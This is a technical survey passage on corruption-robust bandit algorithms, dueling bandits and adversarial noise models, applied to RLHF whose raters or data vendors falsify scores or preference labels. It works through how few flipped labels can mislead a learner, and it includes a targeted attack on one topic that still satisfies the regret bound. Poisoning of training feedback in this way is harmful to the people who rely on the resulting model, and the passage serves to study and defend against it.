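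EXP3.P's √(KT) regret bound is a worst-case figure. When raters are honest and the best option is clearly ahead, other algorithms do better, with regret that grows only with the logarithm of T. Lykouris and colleagues preserve most of this advantage without knowing the budget, but their bound multiplies C∞ by K and by the sum of 1/Δ over the worse options. With ten options, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and a C∞ of 100, the sum is 90 and the bound is 90,000. Gupta and colleagues add KC∞ to the sum instead of multiplying, which gives a bound of 1,090. Their algorithm never discards an option permanently and bases each phase only on the previous phase's scores, so early corruption cannot distort its choices forever.

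Wang and colleagues at one point cite this algorithm as adding a term of C∞ when the budget is unknown, but the theorem has KC∞. Gupta and colleagues describe an attack that makes their algorithm lose that much. The adversary sets the best option's reward to zero throughout one phase. The algorithm then has no usable estimates, so it tries all K options equally in the next phase, which is K times as long. Gupta and colleagues remove the factor K only under extra assumptions, such as knowing the budget or the best option's value.

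An unknown budget is a much more serious problem when corruption happens after the draw. If an algorithm has regret R when everybody is honest, an attack with a budget of order R can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds T. He et al. prove a version of this result for linear bandits with d features, where a budget of order R/d is enough.

In the honest world, option A gives a reward of 0.25 and option B gives 0.125, so the learner loses 0.125 each time it draws B. If its expected regret is at most R, it draws B at most 8R times on average, and at most 16R times with probability at least one half. In the attacked world, B's true reward is 0.375, which makes it the better option, but the adversary lowers the reward to 0.125 each time the learner draws it. The learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it draws B just as rarely. The adversary changes the reward by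 0.25 per draw of B, which totals at most 4R if B is drawn at most 16R times, and the learner loses 0.125 in every round it draws A.

Let T be 1,000,000 and R be 1,000, the square root of T. The adversary needs a budget of at most 4,000, or 0.4% of the number of rounds, which it uses in at most 16,000 rounds. With probability at least one half, the learner chooses the wrong option in the other 984,000 rounds, and its regret rises from 1,000 to at least 123,000.

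The proof uses the learner's regret only in that one honest world, which has a gap of 0.125. An algorithm with logarithmic regret has a regret of about ln(T)/0.125 there, or 110, so a budget of about 440 is enough to mislead it. The faster an algorithm settles on the apparent winner, the fewer scores the adversary has to falsify to hide a better option. Having more options also reduces the budget the adversary needs, because the learner divides its few exploratory draws among more of them.

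The theorem covers every algorithm, randomized or not, but R varies between them. A learner designed to tolerate 10,000 falsified scores explores for longer even if all raters are honest, so its R is larger and an attacker needs a larger budget to defeat it. He and colleagues note that an algorithm with a clean regret of T to the power 0.75, which is about 31,600 for a million rounds, may still learn under a budget that would defeat a near-optimal one. A developer can therefore gain robustness against an unknown budget by accepting slower learning from honest raters.

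This rules out a bound of the form √T + C that holds for every C at once. Wang and colleagues show that any algorithm with a clean regret of order √T must have a corruption term that grows at least as C². Their algorithm achieves √(KT) + KC² by assuming a large corruption budget in the early phases and a smaller one in each later phase. With ten options and 300 falsified scores, KC² is 900,000. The learner in the running example loses at most 1 per round, or 100,000 in total, so the bound is informative only if C is below 100. For an algorithm given in advance the limit that C is at most 300, the added term is 3,000.

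A developer who relies on C must therefore set a budget before training starts. If the true value is higher, the learner's losses can grow in proportion to T, and the data may not show that the budget was too low.

### Options described by features

A learner can test ten versions one by one, but if it chooses among thousands of possible answers, it has to use what it learns about one answer to judge the others. A linear bandit describes each option with d numbers, called features, and assumes that the option's honest value is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner has to find. Anyone who retrains only the last layer of a reward model makes the same assumption.

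Liu and colleagues establish the best achievable regret for a fixed set of options and known corruption budgets. It is d√T + √d × C∞ when corruption happens before the draw and d√T + dC when it happens after. The same algorithm achieves either bound, depending on which budget the developer enters. In each phase, it draws options from a fixed distribution called a G-optimal design, which spreads the draws so that no option's estimated value is much less certain than the others'. At the end of the phase, it estimates the weights and drops every option whose estimated value is too far below the highest.

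The difference between d and √d comes from how much one score can influence the estimates. In a phase of m rounds, a score for option a enters the estimated value of option b with the factor bᵀG⁻¹a / m, where G is the average of aaᵀ under the sampling distribution. The design guarantees that aᵀG⁻¹a is at most d for every option, so bᵀG⁻¹a is at most d by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Averaged over the random draw of a, the square of bᵀG⁻¹a equals bᵀG⁻¹b, which is at most d, so its average size is at most √d. An adversary that commits before the draw gets this average influence per unit of corruption, while an action-adaptive adversary can save its corruption for the draws with the most influence.

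The same pattern holds for K unrelated options. If the learner draws each equally often, a score has K/m influence on its own option and none on the others, an average of 1/m across the K options. The numerators K and 1 are the factors in KC and C∞.

Only a learner that chooses at random can achieve the smaller factor √d. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order d√T + dC∞. An adversary that knows the algorithm can compute the algorithm's next choice, plan a falsification for that option alone, and leave all other entries in its list at zero. The largest entry is then the one carried out, so C∞ equals C and the lower bound of dC applies. A worst-case bound has to allow for such an adversary, even though a paid rater could hardly do this calculation.

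This result covers well-known methods. The algorithm of He and colleagues always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, so it cannot benefit from the weaker adversary. Some earlier elimination algorithms fix how often to try each option within a phase but leave the order unspecified. Implementing such an algorithm with a fixed order makes it deterministic. To claim the √d bound, a developer has to check that the software makes a fresh random draw in every round from the distribution the theorem specifies.

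The bound with √d also requires the same set of options in every round, but in RLHF the prompt usually changes from round to round, and the possible answers change with it. He et al. allow the options to change and prove a bound of d√T + dC against an action-adaptive adversary. Their method gives less weight to a score when the learner is very uncertain about the option, because a false score has the most influence there. For corruption measured by C∞, the best upper bound Liu et al. could report for changing options was d√T + dC∞. Whether the corruption term could be reduced to √d × C∞ was an open problem when they wrote.

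**Honest values that change.** All of these bounds assume that an option's honest value stays the same during training, but users may grow tired of a style or change their standards. Theorists model this by letting an adaptive adversary set new true rewards in each round, while an action-adaptive adversary also falsifies the feedback. For a known corruption budget C, Liu and colleagues proved a bound of √(d³T) + dC. With d = 100 features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the first term is as large as the number of rounds. Di and Gu later improved the bound to d√T + dC, which reduces that term to 100,000 and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm gives each option a radius that can only grow, and limits a score's influence by this radius instead of by the probability of drawing the option, so an adversary gains nothing by waiting for a rare option. The result shows what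 is possible, but it doesn't yet give developers a practical tool, because for a large or continuous set of options the algorithm has to work through a list whose length grows exponentially with d.

The table collects the bounds, without constants and logarithms.

| Setting | Corruption counted by C∞ | Corruption counted by C |
|---|---|---|
| K unrelated options, budget known | √(KT) + C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | √(KT) + KC (Wang and colleagues) |
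| K unrelated options, budget unknown | √(KT) + C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | √(KT) + KC² (Wang and colleagues) |
| d features, fixed options, budget known | d√T + √d × C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | d√T + dC (He and colleagues) |
| d features, new options each round, budget known | d√T + dC∞ (He and colleagues) | d√T + dC (He and colleagues) |
| d features, true rewards set by an adversary, budget known | d√T + √d × C∞ (Liu and colleagues) | d√T + dC (Di and Gu) |

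An unknown budget has the same lopsided effect when options are described by features as when they are unrelated. Liu and colleagues describe a general method that removes the need to know C∞ but adds a factor of log T. When C is unknown, He and colleagues assume a budget of √T. Their algorithm then has regret of order d√T as long as C stays below √T, and no useful guarantee above it. In the running example, √T is about 316, so the 300 falsified scores fall just within the assumed budget.

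### Which count gives the smaller bound for six malicious raters

None of these papers applies its bounds to a workforce of raters, so the calculation below is inferred from their definitions. It assumes that the platform assigns tasks without regard to the answers, so the six malicious raters handle 3,000 rounds that do not depend on what the learner draws. Honest raters handle the other 97,000 rounds and would report any answer truthfully, so those rounds add nothing to C∞. If the learner could have drawn an answer that the six want to falsify in each of the 3,000 rounds, C∞ is 3,000 and C is 300.

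With 100 features and a fixed set of options, the corruption term is dC = 100 × 300 = 30,000 for an action-adaptive adversary and √d × C∞ = 10 × 3,000 = 30,000 for a history-adaptive adversary. The terms are equal because the factor d is ten times √d and the count C∞ is ten times the count C.

The action-adaptive term, dC, is smaller than √d × C∞ whenever C/C∞ is below 1/√d. With 100 features, the break-even point is one falsified score in ten. If the six raters falsify 100 of their 3,000 scores, dC drops to 10,000 while √d × C∞ stays at 30,000. If they falsify half, dC rises to 150,000, which is more than the learner could lose. With 10,000 features, the break-even point is one score in a hundred. For K unrelated options it is one in K, which for the ten versions is again one in ten.

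Neither the action-adaptive nor the history-adaptive assumption is always the more cautious choice. The action-adaptive bound is smaller for a careful saboteur who falsifies few scores to avoid detection, while the history-adaptive bound better covers a crude one who falsifies nearly all of them, even though he too reads every answer before scoring it.

Both bounds are high in absolute terms. The term without corruption, d√T, is about 31,600, so each bound comes to about 61,600 out of a possible loss of 100,000. Constants and logarithms would push it higher. A developer can use the comparison to see which assumption gives the smaller bound, but it is little help in predicting how well the model will turn out.

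The developer also has to justify the number used in the bound. If all they know is that six raters are malicious, they can't assume that those raters falsify only a tenth of their scores, so they have to allow for C = 3,000. The action-adaptive term is then 300,000, and only the history-adaptive bound is informative. Using C = 300 requires evidence of a limit on how often malicious raters lie, while using C∞ = 3,000 requires control over who receives which task. If the six raters could pick tasks after seeing the answers, any of the 100,000 rounds could be corrupted. The history-adaptive term would then be 1,000,000, while dC would still be 30,000 for 300 falsified scores.

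The break-even calculation does not apply when prompts change from round to round, as they do in most RLHF. For the six raters, the proven term is then dC∞, or 300,000, under the weaker adversary and dC, or 30,000, under the action-adaptive one. Since C never exceeds C∞, the action-adaptive bound is at least as good at every rate of falsification, so a developer with changing prompts can't get a better bound from the table by assuming the weaker adversary.

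## Picking the bound when raters compare two answers during training

A comparison gives the learner less information than a score does. A rater who prefers answer A to answer B may think both are excellent or both are poor, so the learner has to infer rewards from many comparisons. Theorems about corrupted comparisons therefore include a constant for how much information one comparison provides. As with the theorems about scores, some assume the adversary acts before the learner picks its pair of answers, and others assume it acts after.

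### Corrupting a whole table or a single label

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) studies K options, one of which beats each of the others more than half the time. In every round, a table is filled with random outcomes for every possible comparison. The adversary is history-adaptive. It knows what happened in earlier rounds, sees the current table, and can reverse any entries. The learner then chooses a pair and sees the resulting entry for that pair.

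The learner keeps one option as its champion and draws a challenger at random, drawing apparently weak options less often. A challenger replaces the champion once it has won most of their comparisons. The method builds on Gupta and colleagues' method for scores, and both draw options at random and never permanently discard one. Let E be the number of reversed table entries that involve the best option, and Δ the amount by which the best option's win rate against its closest rival exceeds one half. The corruption term is K²E/Δ. With K = 10 options and Δ = 0.3, each reversed entry can add about 333 to the regret, ignoring constants.

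*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) reduces the corruption term to 2E. Its method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one option and is penalized if that option loses the comparison. If the best of ten options wins 80% of its comparisons with each of the others, the bound for 100,000 rounds, including constants, is about 1,800 + 2E. This bound holds on average over the learner's random draws, whereas the bound of Agarwal and colleagues holds with high probability.

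E can be much larger than the exposed-round count C∞. Suppose the six malicious raters want the best of ten model versions to lose. That version has nine entries in the table in each of their 3,000 rounds, so E could reach 27,000 while C∞ is 3,000. The proof in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* also works with C∞, because the regret in a round depends only on how the best option compares with the two options the learner picked, and corruption changes each of those outcomes by at most 1. The paper does not state this. Replacing 2E with 2C∞ gives a bound of about 7,800, out of a possible loss of 30,000.

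Di and colleagues instead use an action-adaptive adversary, which flips only the label of the chosen pair. One of their two reasons for abandoning the table is that a theorem for K separate options is of little use in RLHF, where there are too many possible answers to test individually. This is a good reason when the options are answers to prompts, but a developer choosing among ten model versions can still use the older theorems.

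Their other reason is that real adversaries respond to the pair they are shown, as paid raters do. As with scores, however, the table model still covers such raters if the developer uses C∞. The newer model adds a bound in terms of C.

*Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an adversary needs few flips once it can see the pair. Its attacker knows the pair and the label but not the true win rates, and changes labels only when a chosen target option is in the pair. Against RUCB, a widely used algorithm with no protection, the attacker needs on the order of K ln T flips, for K options and T rounds, to make the learner choose the target in all but about K² ln T rounds. With ten options and 100,000 rounds, that is roughly 115 flips and 1,150 exceptions, without constants. The running example's 300 false labels would be more than enough.

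### The bound and the slope of the preference curve

As in a linear bandit, Di and colleagues describe each answer by d known features. For a known budget C, their algorithm has regret of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

where T is the number of comparisons. Apart from κ, both the clean term, d√T, and the corruption term, dC, are the same as for numerical scores.

The constant κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of winning. For the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, the slope at a difference x is 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ). The slope is 0.25 at x = 0, where raising the difference by 0.1 moves the win probability from 50% to 52.5%. It is about 0.105 at x = 2, where the same increase moves the probability only from 88.1% to 89.1%. The learner needs more comparisons to detect the same change in reward where the curve is flatter.

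If reward differences never exceed 2, κ is 0.105 and both terms of the bound grow by a factor of about 9.5. For the running example with ten features, the clean term is about 30,100 and the corruption term about 28,600, for a total of 58,700. The largest possible loss is 400,000, because the regret counts both answers in each pair and each can fall short by 2. With 100 features the bound would be 587,000, which is useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

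The factor also rises quickly with the range of rewards, from about 57 for differences up to 4 to about 405 for differences up to 6. For the logistic curve, Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that estimates the slope separately for each comparison. As the learner improves, it mostly compares good answers with similar rewards, where the slope is close to 0.25. This removes κ from the √T term but adds a term of order d²/κ² that does not grow with T. The bound for the running example falls to about 41,800.

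The corruption term keeps its factor 1/κ because, as Di and colleagues explain, an adversary that sees the pair can save its flips for pairs on the flat part of the curve. They do not prove that the factor is unavoidable for the logistic curve, because their lower bound uses a curve with constant slope across its useful range.

### How weighting limits a false label

Di and colleagues adapt the weighting that He and colleagues use for scores, so that a comparison counts for less when the learner is uncertain about it:

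1. Subtract the features of one answer from those of the other to get a vector φ, which gives the direction of the comparison.
2. Record the evidence so far in a matrix V = λI + κ × Σ wφφᵀ, where the sum runs over all earlier comparisons, w is the weight of each and λ is a small constant.
3. Compute the uncertainty of the new comparison, u = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). It is small if earlier comparisons covered the same direction.
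4. Set the weight to w = min(1, cap/u), with cap = √d/(C√κ).
5. Receive the label and refit the reward by maximum likelihood, counting each comparison according to its weight.
6. For the next prompt, pick the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty.

For example, with two features (accuracy and politeness), λ = 1, κ = 0.105 and a budget of 30 false labels, the cap is 0.145. Suppose the weights of earlier comparisons total 10,000 for answers that differ only in accuracy and 10 for answers that differ only in politeness. The entries of V are then 1,051 for accuracy and 2.05 for politeness.

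Suppose a malicious rater falsifies one label in each direction, and each φ has length 1. For accuracy, u is 0.031, which is below the cap, so the false label gets full weight. It still shifts the estimated weight of accuracy by at most 0.001, because so many other labels contribute to that estimate. For politeness, u is 0.70. A false label with full weight could shift the estimate by up to 0.49, but the procedure gives it a weight of 0.21, which limits the shift to 0.10.

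Honest labels about politeness also get a weight of 0.21, so the learner needs almost five times as many of them. It can't avoid this because it can't identify the false labels. It must also fix the weight before the label arrives, a requirement that Ni and Lai (2026) stress for their version of the method in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*.

The regret bound follows from the cap. Each false label adds at most w × u to the learner's margin of error, and w × u never exceeds the cap. All C false labels together add at most C × cap, or √(d/κ), which is about as much as ordinary noise adds, so the margin no longer grows with C. Rounds with full weight add d√T/κ to the regret, and rounds with reduced weight add dC/κ.

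### Why no algorithm can do better

Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of order (d√T + dC)/κ. Their argument for the corruption term, dC/κ, resembles the one for numerical scores, in which the adversary makes all options look alike.

In each of ten possible worlds, a different option has a reward of 0.25 and beats every other option 75% of the time. The other nine are worth 0, and each beats the others half the time. The adversary replaces the label with a coin toss in the first 300 comparisons that include the good option. After 750 rounds, the learner has made 1,500 picks, two per round, so at most five options can have appeared 300 times. If the good option is one of the other five, every label so far has been a coin toss, and the learner has picked worthless options more than 1,200 times and lost over 300. With more options or a larger budget, this loss grows in proportion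 to d × C. To bring in κ, the proof flattens the curve and stretches the rewards by 1/κ, which leaves the labels unchanged and multiplies the loss by 1/κ.

The adversary in this proof has to know which option is good and whether that option is in the current pair, but it never uses the honest label. A malicious rater who can judge quality learns both facts by reading the answers, so assuming the adversary also knows the honest label does not make the bound too pessimistic for human raters.

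As with scores, an adversary that has to commit before the choice uses up its budget much sooner, here after 300 rounds. For K unrelated options, the two adversaries are provably different, because the lower bound against an action-adaptive adversary is of order KC, while the algorithm in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* has a corruption term of only 2C∞ against an adversary that commits first. This comparison combines results from two papers and appears in neither. Agarwal and colleagues prove that even a non-adaptive adversary can cause a loss proportional to its budget, so no algorithm can eliminate the corruption term.

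Lyu and colleagues propose a defence for RUCB that widens the algorithm's margin of error according to the budget, and they state its regret as K² ln T + C√(ln T). If the lower bound is of order KC, this formula cannot be right for every number of options, because its corruption term has no factor K. It makes sense only if K stays fixed while T grows.

For contextual comparisons, where prompts change and features describe the answers, no one appears to have proved a separation between adaptive and oblivious adversaries. Liu and colleagues proved one for numerical scores with a fixed set of options, but it doesn't carry over automatically. A proof would need an algorithm whose corruption term grows more slowly than dC∞ when the adversary commits first. Di and colleagues' algorithm is an unlikely candidate because it chooses its pair of answers deterministically, like He and colleagues' algorithm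 for scores. Until someone proves a separation, a developer with changing prompts also gets no better bound by assuming an oblivious adversary.

### When the number of false labels is unknown

The algorithm of Di and colleagues needs to know the budget C, which determines the cap, while those of Agarwal and colleagues and of Saha and Gaillard don't. If the developer doesn't know C, Di and colleagues suggest assuming a threshold, as He and colleagues do for scores. The bound then holds with the threshold in place of C, but only while the true number of false labels stays below the threshold.

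A higher threshold raises the developer's total bound even if every rater is honest. In the running example with ten features, a threshold of √T, or 316, gives a total bound of about 60,200. A threshold of 3,000 would cover the case where the six malicious raters falsify every comparison they rate, but it would raise the bound to about 315,800 out of a possible 400,000.

Di and colleagues use the impossibility theorem of He and colleagues to argue that √T is the best choice for a learner that must also be nearly optimal when raters are honest.

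Stronger guarantees are possible when the adversary commits before the learner chooses. For numerical scores with changing options, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of d√T + d^1.5 × C∞ that doesn't require knowing C∞ in advance. The bound applies if each round's set of options depends only on the previous set and the influence of earlier sets fades quickly. Di and colleagues note that one general method for avoiding the need to know the budget works only against adversaries that commit first.

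### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

**Repeated queries.** A developer can also ask for several labels on the same comparison. Ni and Lai describe an online RLHF method by Yang and others (2025) that repeats its queries and assumes a limit on how much an attacker can corrupt the feedback on each trajectory (a complete sequence of the model's actions). *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also lists this method among those for resisting attacks during online training. With five labels per comparison, the 100,000 labels in the running example would cover only 20,000 different pairs.

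**Rare bad outcomes.** Ni and Lai ask for one label per trajectory and compare each trajectory with a fixed reference. They measure the learner by its average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes instead of over all of them. For T comparisons, their bound is

(d/κ) × √(T/α) + dC/(κα)

When α is 0.05, only the worst 5% of outcomes count. The clean term then grows by a factor of 4.5 and the corruption term by a factor of 20. The corruption term grows more because the measure can give a single bad outcome up to 20 times its normal weight, and an adversary can concentrate its false labels on such outcomes, while honest noise is spread over all outcomes. In the running example with ten features, the corruption term would rise from 28,600 to about 571,000, which is more than the learner could lose.

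Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with two-dimensional rewards and 6,000 comparisons, 20 of them falsely labeled, a rate similar to the running example's. Under four kinds of attack, the weighted method had an average regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for the same method with equal weights and a wider margin of error. A learner that ignored corruption could do better than both because it explored less. But with 80 false labels, the range it computed for the reward weights excluded the true values at some point in all ten runs.

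In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) let M sources label every comparison. A budget ω limits how far each source's preference probabilities may depart from the ideal ones, summed over T rounds. With suitable weights, regret is of order √(T/M) + ω. They also construct a case in which an optimistic algorithm that pools all labels equally and allows only for random noise has regret of order ω√T.

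If the running example's whole workforce counts as one source, its 300 false labels make ω at most 300. Ignoring constants, the weighted bound is then about 600, while the unweighted algorithm could lose about 95,000 out of a possible 100,000. This could happen because the bias enters the algorithm's reward estimate and the algorithm assigns that estimate high confidence, so it keeps choosing the wrong answers. Shi and colleagues prove only that a learner that ignores corruption can fail this badly, and the simulation by Ni and Lai shows that it does not always do so.

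Adding honest raters reduces the noise term √(T/M) but does not change ω. Every source has to stay within the same budget, so ω must be large enough for the worst source. The model also requires the sources' labels to be independent once the pair is known, which rules out raters who copy one another's answers.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) adapts the weights to feedback that arrives late. In simulations with an average delay of 100 rounds and 10 to 20 false labels, its algorithm had lower regret than earlier methods, including robust ones.

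The table lists the bounds for one label per round, without constants and with most logarithms omitted.

| Source | Options | Adversary | Regret | Budget needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | K unrelated | history-adaptive | K²E/Δ + K³/Δ² | no |
| Saha and Gaillard | K unrelated | commits before the choice | K/Δ + E | no |
| Lyu and colleagues | K unrelated, K fixed | action-adaptive | K² + C | yes |
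| Di and colleagues | d features | action-adaptive | d√T/κ + dC/κ | yes |
| Di and colleagues, logistic curve | d features | action-adaptive | d√T + dC/κ + d²/κ² | yes |
| Ni and Lai, worst fraction α | d features | action-adaptive | (d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα) | yes |

### What language-model training does not satisfy

The bounds with d features assume that the features are known in advance and never change. A language model learns its own features and changes them with every update, so a record of which directions earlier comparisons covered soon goes out of date. Di and colleagues list nonlinear rewards, such as those of neural networks, as a limitation and leave them to future work.

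Retraining only the last layer of a reward model avoids this problem. But if that layer has 4,096 features and κ is 0.105, the theorem guarantees nothing until T reaches about 95 million comparisons, even if no label is false, because until then the clean term d√T/κ is larger than the greatest possible loss.

The algorithms also choose answers differently from a language model, which samples them. Di and colleagues' algorithm searches all available answers for the pair with the highest score. Ni and Lai assume an exact solution to a harder planning problem, which they find in their small simulation by enumerating the possibilities. No developer can search every possible text. The theorems also leave out the penalty that keeps the policy near the starting model, and they assume the reward is refit after each label, whereas developers usually train on batches.

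The theorem assumes that honest raters share a single reward function and follow a known preference curve. Real raters disagree about matters such as length and tone, so some honest labels would count as corrupted under the theorem. Shi and colleagues include such disagreement in ω, which avoids assuming that raters are identical but leaves less of the budget for malicious raters.

Di and colleagues' theorem allows a wider range of prompts. Its proof doesn't require them to come from a fixed distribution, so they can depend on earlier rounds, and a malicious user can write them.

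Even when all the assumptions hold, regret is a poor measure of a targeted attack. Suppose an attacker wants the model to give the worst possible answer on one topic that appears in one of every 1,000 prompts. If the attack succeeds every time, it affects 100 of the 100,000 comparisons and adds at most 400 to the regret. The bound for the running example is 58,700, so the learner could satisfy it and still give the worst answer on that topic every time.

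## Picking the noise model for a preference dataset collected once

If a developer collects all labels before training starts, an adversary cannot observe the learner before falsifying them. Adversaries can still differ in whether they see the rest of the dataset before deciding what to falsify, and in whether they choose the comparisons they falsify or are limited to the ones they receive.

Statisticians and learning theorists have studied both differences, mostly with data other than preference labels. They assume that each example comes independently from a fixed source, which in RLHF would be a source of prompts and pairs of answers. Their theorems give the number of examples a learner needs, or the error that remains however many it gets, instead of regret.

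### Oblivious, malicious and nasty noise

An oblivious adversary commits to its changes before anyone draws the sample. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) models this adversary as replacing the honest source with an altered one that differs on at most a share η of examples. The adversary can still be selective about which examples it changes. The six raters' rule about a company counts as oblivious here too, because it does not depend on what else the dataset contains.

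*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with stronger adversaries. Under malicious noise, each example is selected at random with probability η, and the adversary may replace the selected ones. When replacing an example, the adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace, again a share η on average.

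| Noise model | Who picks the positions | What the adversary sees before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination (additions only) | chance | nothing of the sample |
| General oblivious contamination | the adversary, by a rule fixed in advance | nothing of the sample |
| Malicious noise | chance | earlier examples |
| Strong malicious noise | chance | the whole sample |
| Nasty noise, or strong contamination | the adversary | the whole sample |

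In all five models, the adversary may supply an entire false example, including the prompt and the answers. If the adversary can change only labels, Blanc and Valiant call the oblivious version agnostic noise and the version that sees the sample nasty classification noise.

In the running example, a platform that assigns tasks at random gives the six malicious raters 3,000 comparisons they did not choose. This resembles malicious noise at a rate of 3%. In that model, coin tosses determine which comparisons are exposed, so the total would vary, but usually by no more than about 110, which makes little difference. A much more important difference is that the raters can change only the labels, while malicious noise allows changes to whole examples. The model therefore better describes users who write their own prompts, since they can contribute whole examples.

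A data vendor that can edit the delivered file chooses which labels to change. If it changes 300, the nasty noise model applies at a rate of 0.3%. That model also covers the six raters when they falsify 300 labels, because a nasty adversary could have picked the same 300. The malicious rate therefore reflects how many comparisons are exposed and the nasty rate how many are falsified, a distinction similar to the one between C∞ and C for feedback in rounds.

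### How much an adversary gains by seeing the sample

Blanc and Valiant prove that an adversary gains little by seeing the sample if the learner can afford many more examples. Take any algorithm that performs a task with n examples despite an oblivious adversary. The developer collects a larger number m, draws n of them at random without replacement, and runs the algorithm on those. Against a sample-adaptive adversary with the same budget, this procedure does as well as the original did against the oblivious one, except that the probability of success may differ by up to ε. The required m is of order

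n⁴ × (ln D)² / ε⁴

The degree D is the number of versions of an example that the adversary can produce, including the unaltered one.

A simple case shows why subsampling helps. Suppose honest examples are 0 or 1 with equal probability and the adversary may change half of the sample. It looks at the sample and changes every example to the more common value. A random subsample of two is then 0, 0 half the time and 1, 1 the other half. An oblivious adversary could produce the same pattern by tossing a coin beforehand and making everything 0 or everything 1, although no single oblivious plan produces it. Choosing at random between two fixed plans is never better than always using the better one, so the adversary gained nothing by looking at the sample.

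The proof extends this idea to every sample-adaptive adversary:

1. Reveal k randomly chosen examples from the corrupted dataset. For some k up to about n² ln D / ε², the examples in a random subsample of the rest are then nearly independent of one another. This step relies on a result from statistical physics and computer science called the pinning lemma.
2. The revealed examples contain at most k ln D units of information about the honest versions of the others. If m is of order n² k ln D / ε², this information is spread so thinly that each remaining example still looks like a draw from a source that an oblivious adversary could have chosen.
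3. Each possible set of revealed examples then corresponds to one oblivious plan, and the sample-adaptive adversary is equivalent to a random choice among these plans.

Substituting the k from the first step into the m from the second gives the fourth power of n.

For a binary preference label, D is 2 because the adversary can only keep or flip the label. This makes (ln D)² 0.48, and the number of possible prompts and answers does not enter the formula. If the adversary could also rewrite a 1,000-token answer using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln D would be about 10,800 and m would grow by a factor of about 240 million.

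The formula is impractical even for label flips. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, it requires about 5 × 10¹⁵ labels, ignoring constants. With 100,000 labels, it would let a developer train on a subsample of only two. Blanc and Valiant nevertheless advise practitioners to try subsampling. But training on 1,000 of the 100,000 labels here would discard 99% of the honest ones and leave the expected share of false ones at 0.3%. Subsampling also cannot protect a reward model that already fails against a fixed rule about a company.

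For some learners, a more direct argument requires no extra data. Suppose a learner picks the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Flipping 300 of 100,000 labels changes any rule's disagreement rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. On honest labels, the chosen rule's disagreement rate is therefore within 0.6 points of the best candidate's, apart from ordinary sampling error. This holds even if the adversary read the whole file before choosing which labels to flip. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, make the same general point about classification and consider a gap in required sample size between adaptive and oblivious adversaries unlikely there. However, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long to compute.

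The same reasoning applies to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit if the estimated reward difference between two answers is capped. Flipping a label changes its log-likelihood by exactly that difference. With a cap of 2, the 300 flips change any reward model's average log-likelihood by at most 0.006, so the fitted model's average on honest labels is within 0.012 of the best model's. If the best model is correct, the root-mean-square error in the estimated preference probabilities is at most about 8 percentage points, again apart from sampling error. The error on a rare topic can be much larger, but the limit on the overall error holds whether or not the adversary sees the sample.

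### Tasks where seeing the sample does help

The polynomial increase in Blanc and Valiant's theorem is not just a weakness of their proof. Canonne and colleagues found a task where a sample-adaptive adversary forces the learner to use more data. The learner has to decide whether the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples it needs is

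- **sample-adaptive:** max(√d/α², dη²/α⁴)
- **oblivious:** max(√d/α², dη³/α⁴, min((dη)^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α²))

With a million dimensions, a distance of 0.1 and 1% corruption, the learner needs about 215,000 examples against the oblivious adversary and 1,000,000 against the sample-adaptive one. The gap remains even if the adversary can only add examples.

Canonne and colleagues see secrecy as a possible partial defence, since an attacker who cannot see the training data may do less damage. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset adds little robustness. The two papers agree on the mathematics, but Blanc and Valiant treat any polynomial increase in sample size as small, and a developer who pays for each label might disagree.

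The gap also depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues report that estimating a mean, unlike testing it, takes the same order of data against either adversary, and that covariance estimation and linear regression seem to behave the same way. They also give strong evidence that, even for mean testing, the gap disappears for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. Fitting a reward model is closer to regression than to mean testing.

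Blanc and Valiant give a simpler separation. A source draws items uniformly from an unknown set, and the learner has to estimate how many items the set contains. If it contains a million, repeats become common after a few thousand draws, and the learner can use them to estimate the set's size. An oblivious adversary that removes half of the source's output cannot prevent this. A sample-adaptive adversary that deletes half of the sample can remove every repeat, and the learner then needs on the order of a million draws. The degree is 2 here as well, because the adversary can only keep or delete an item, so a low degree does not always eliminate the polynomial increase in sample size.

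The gap can even be infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious adversary adds examples, but not when a sample-adaptive one does. The adaptive adversary adds the points that another adversary would have deleted from a sample of a different distribution, so the two cases look alike. This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem, in which the extra data needed to resist added examples grows with the logarithm of the number of possible examples, which is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call their problem somewhat contrived.

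The adversaries in these three separations add, replace or delete whole examples rather than flip labels. A vendor could do this to a preference file, but a rater usually cannot.

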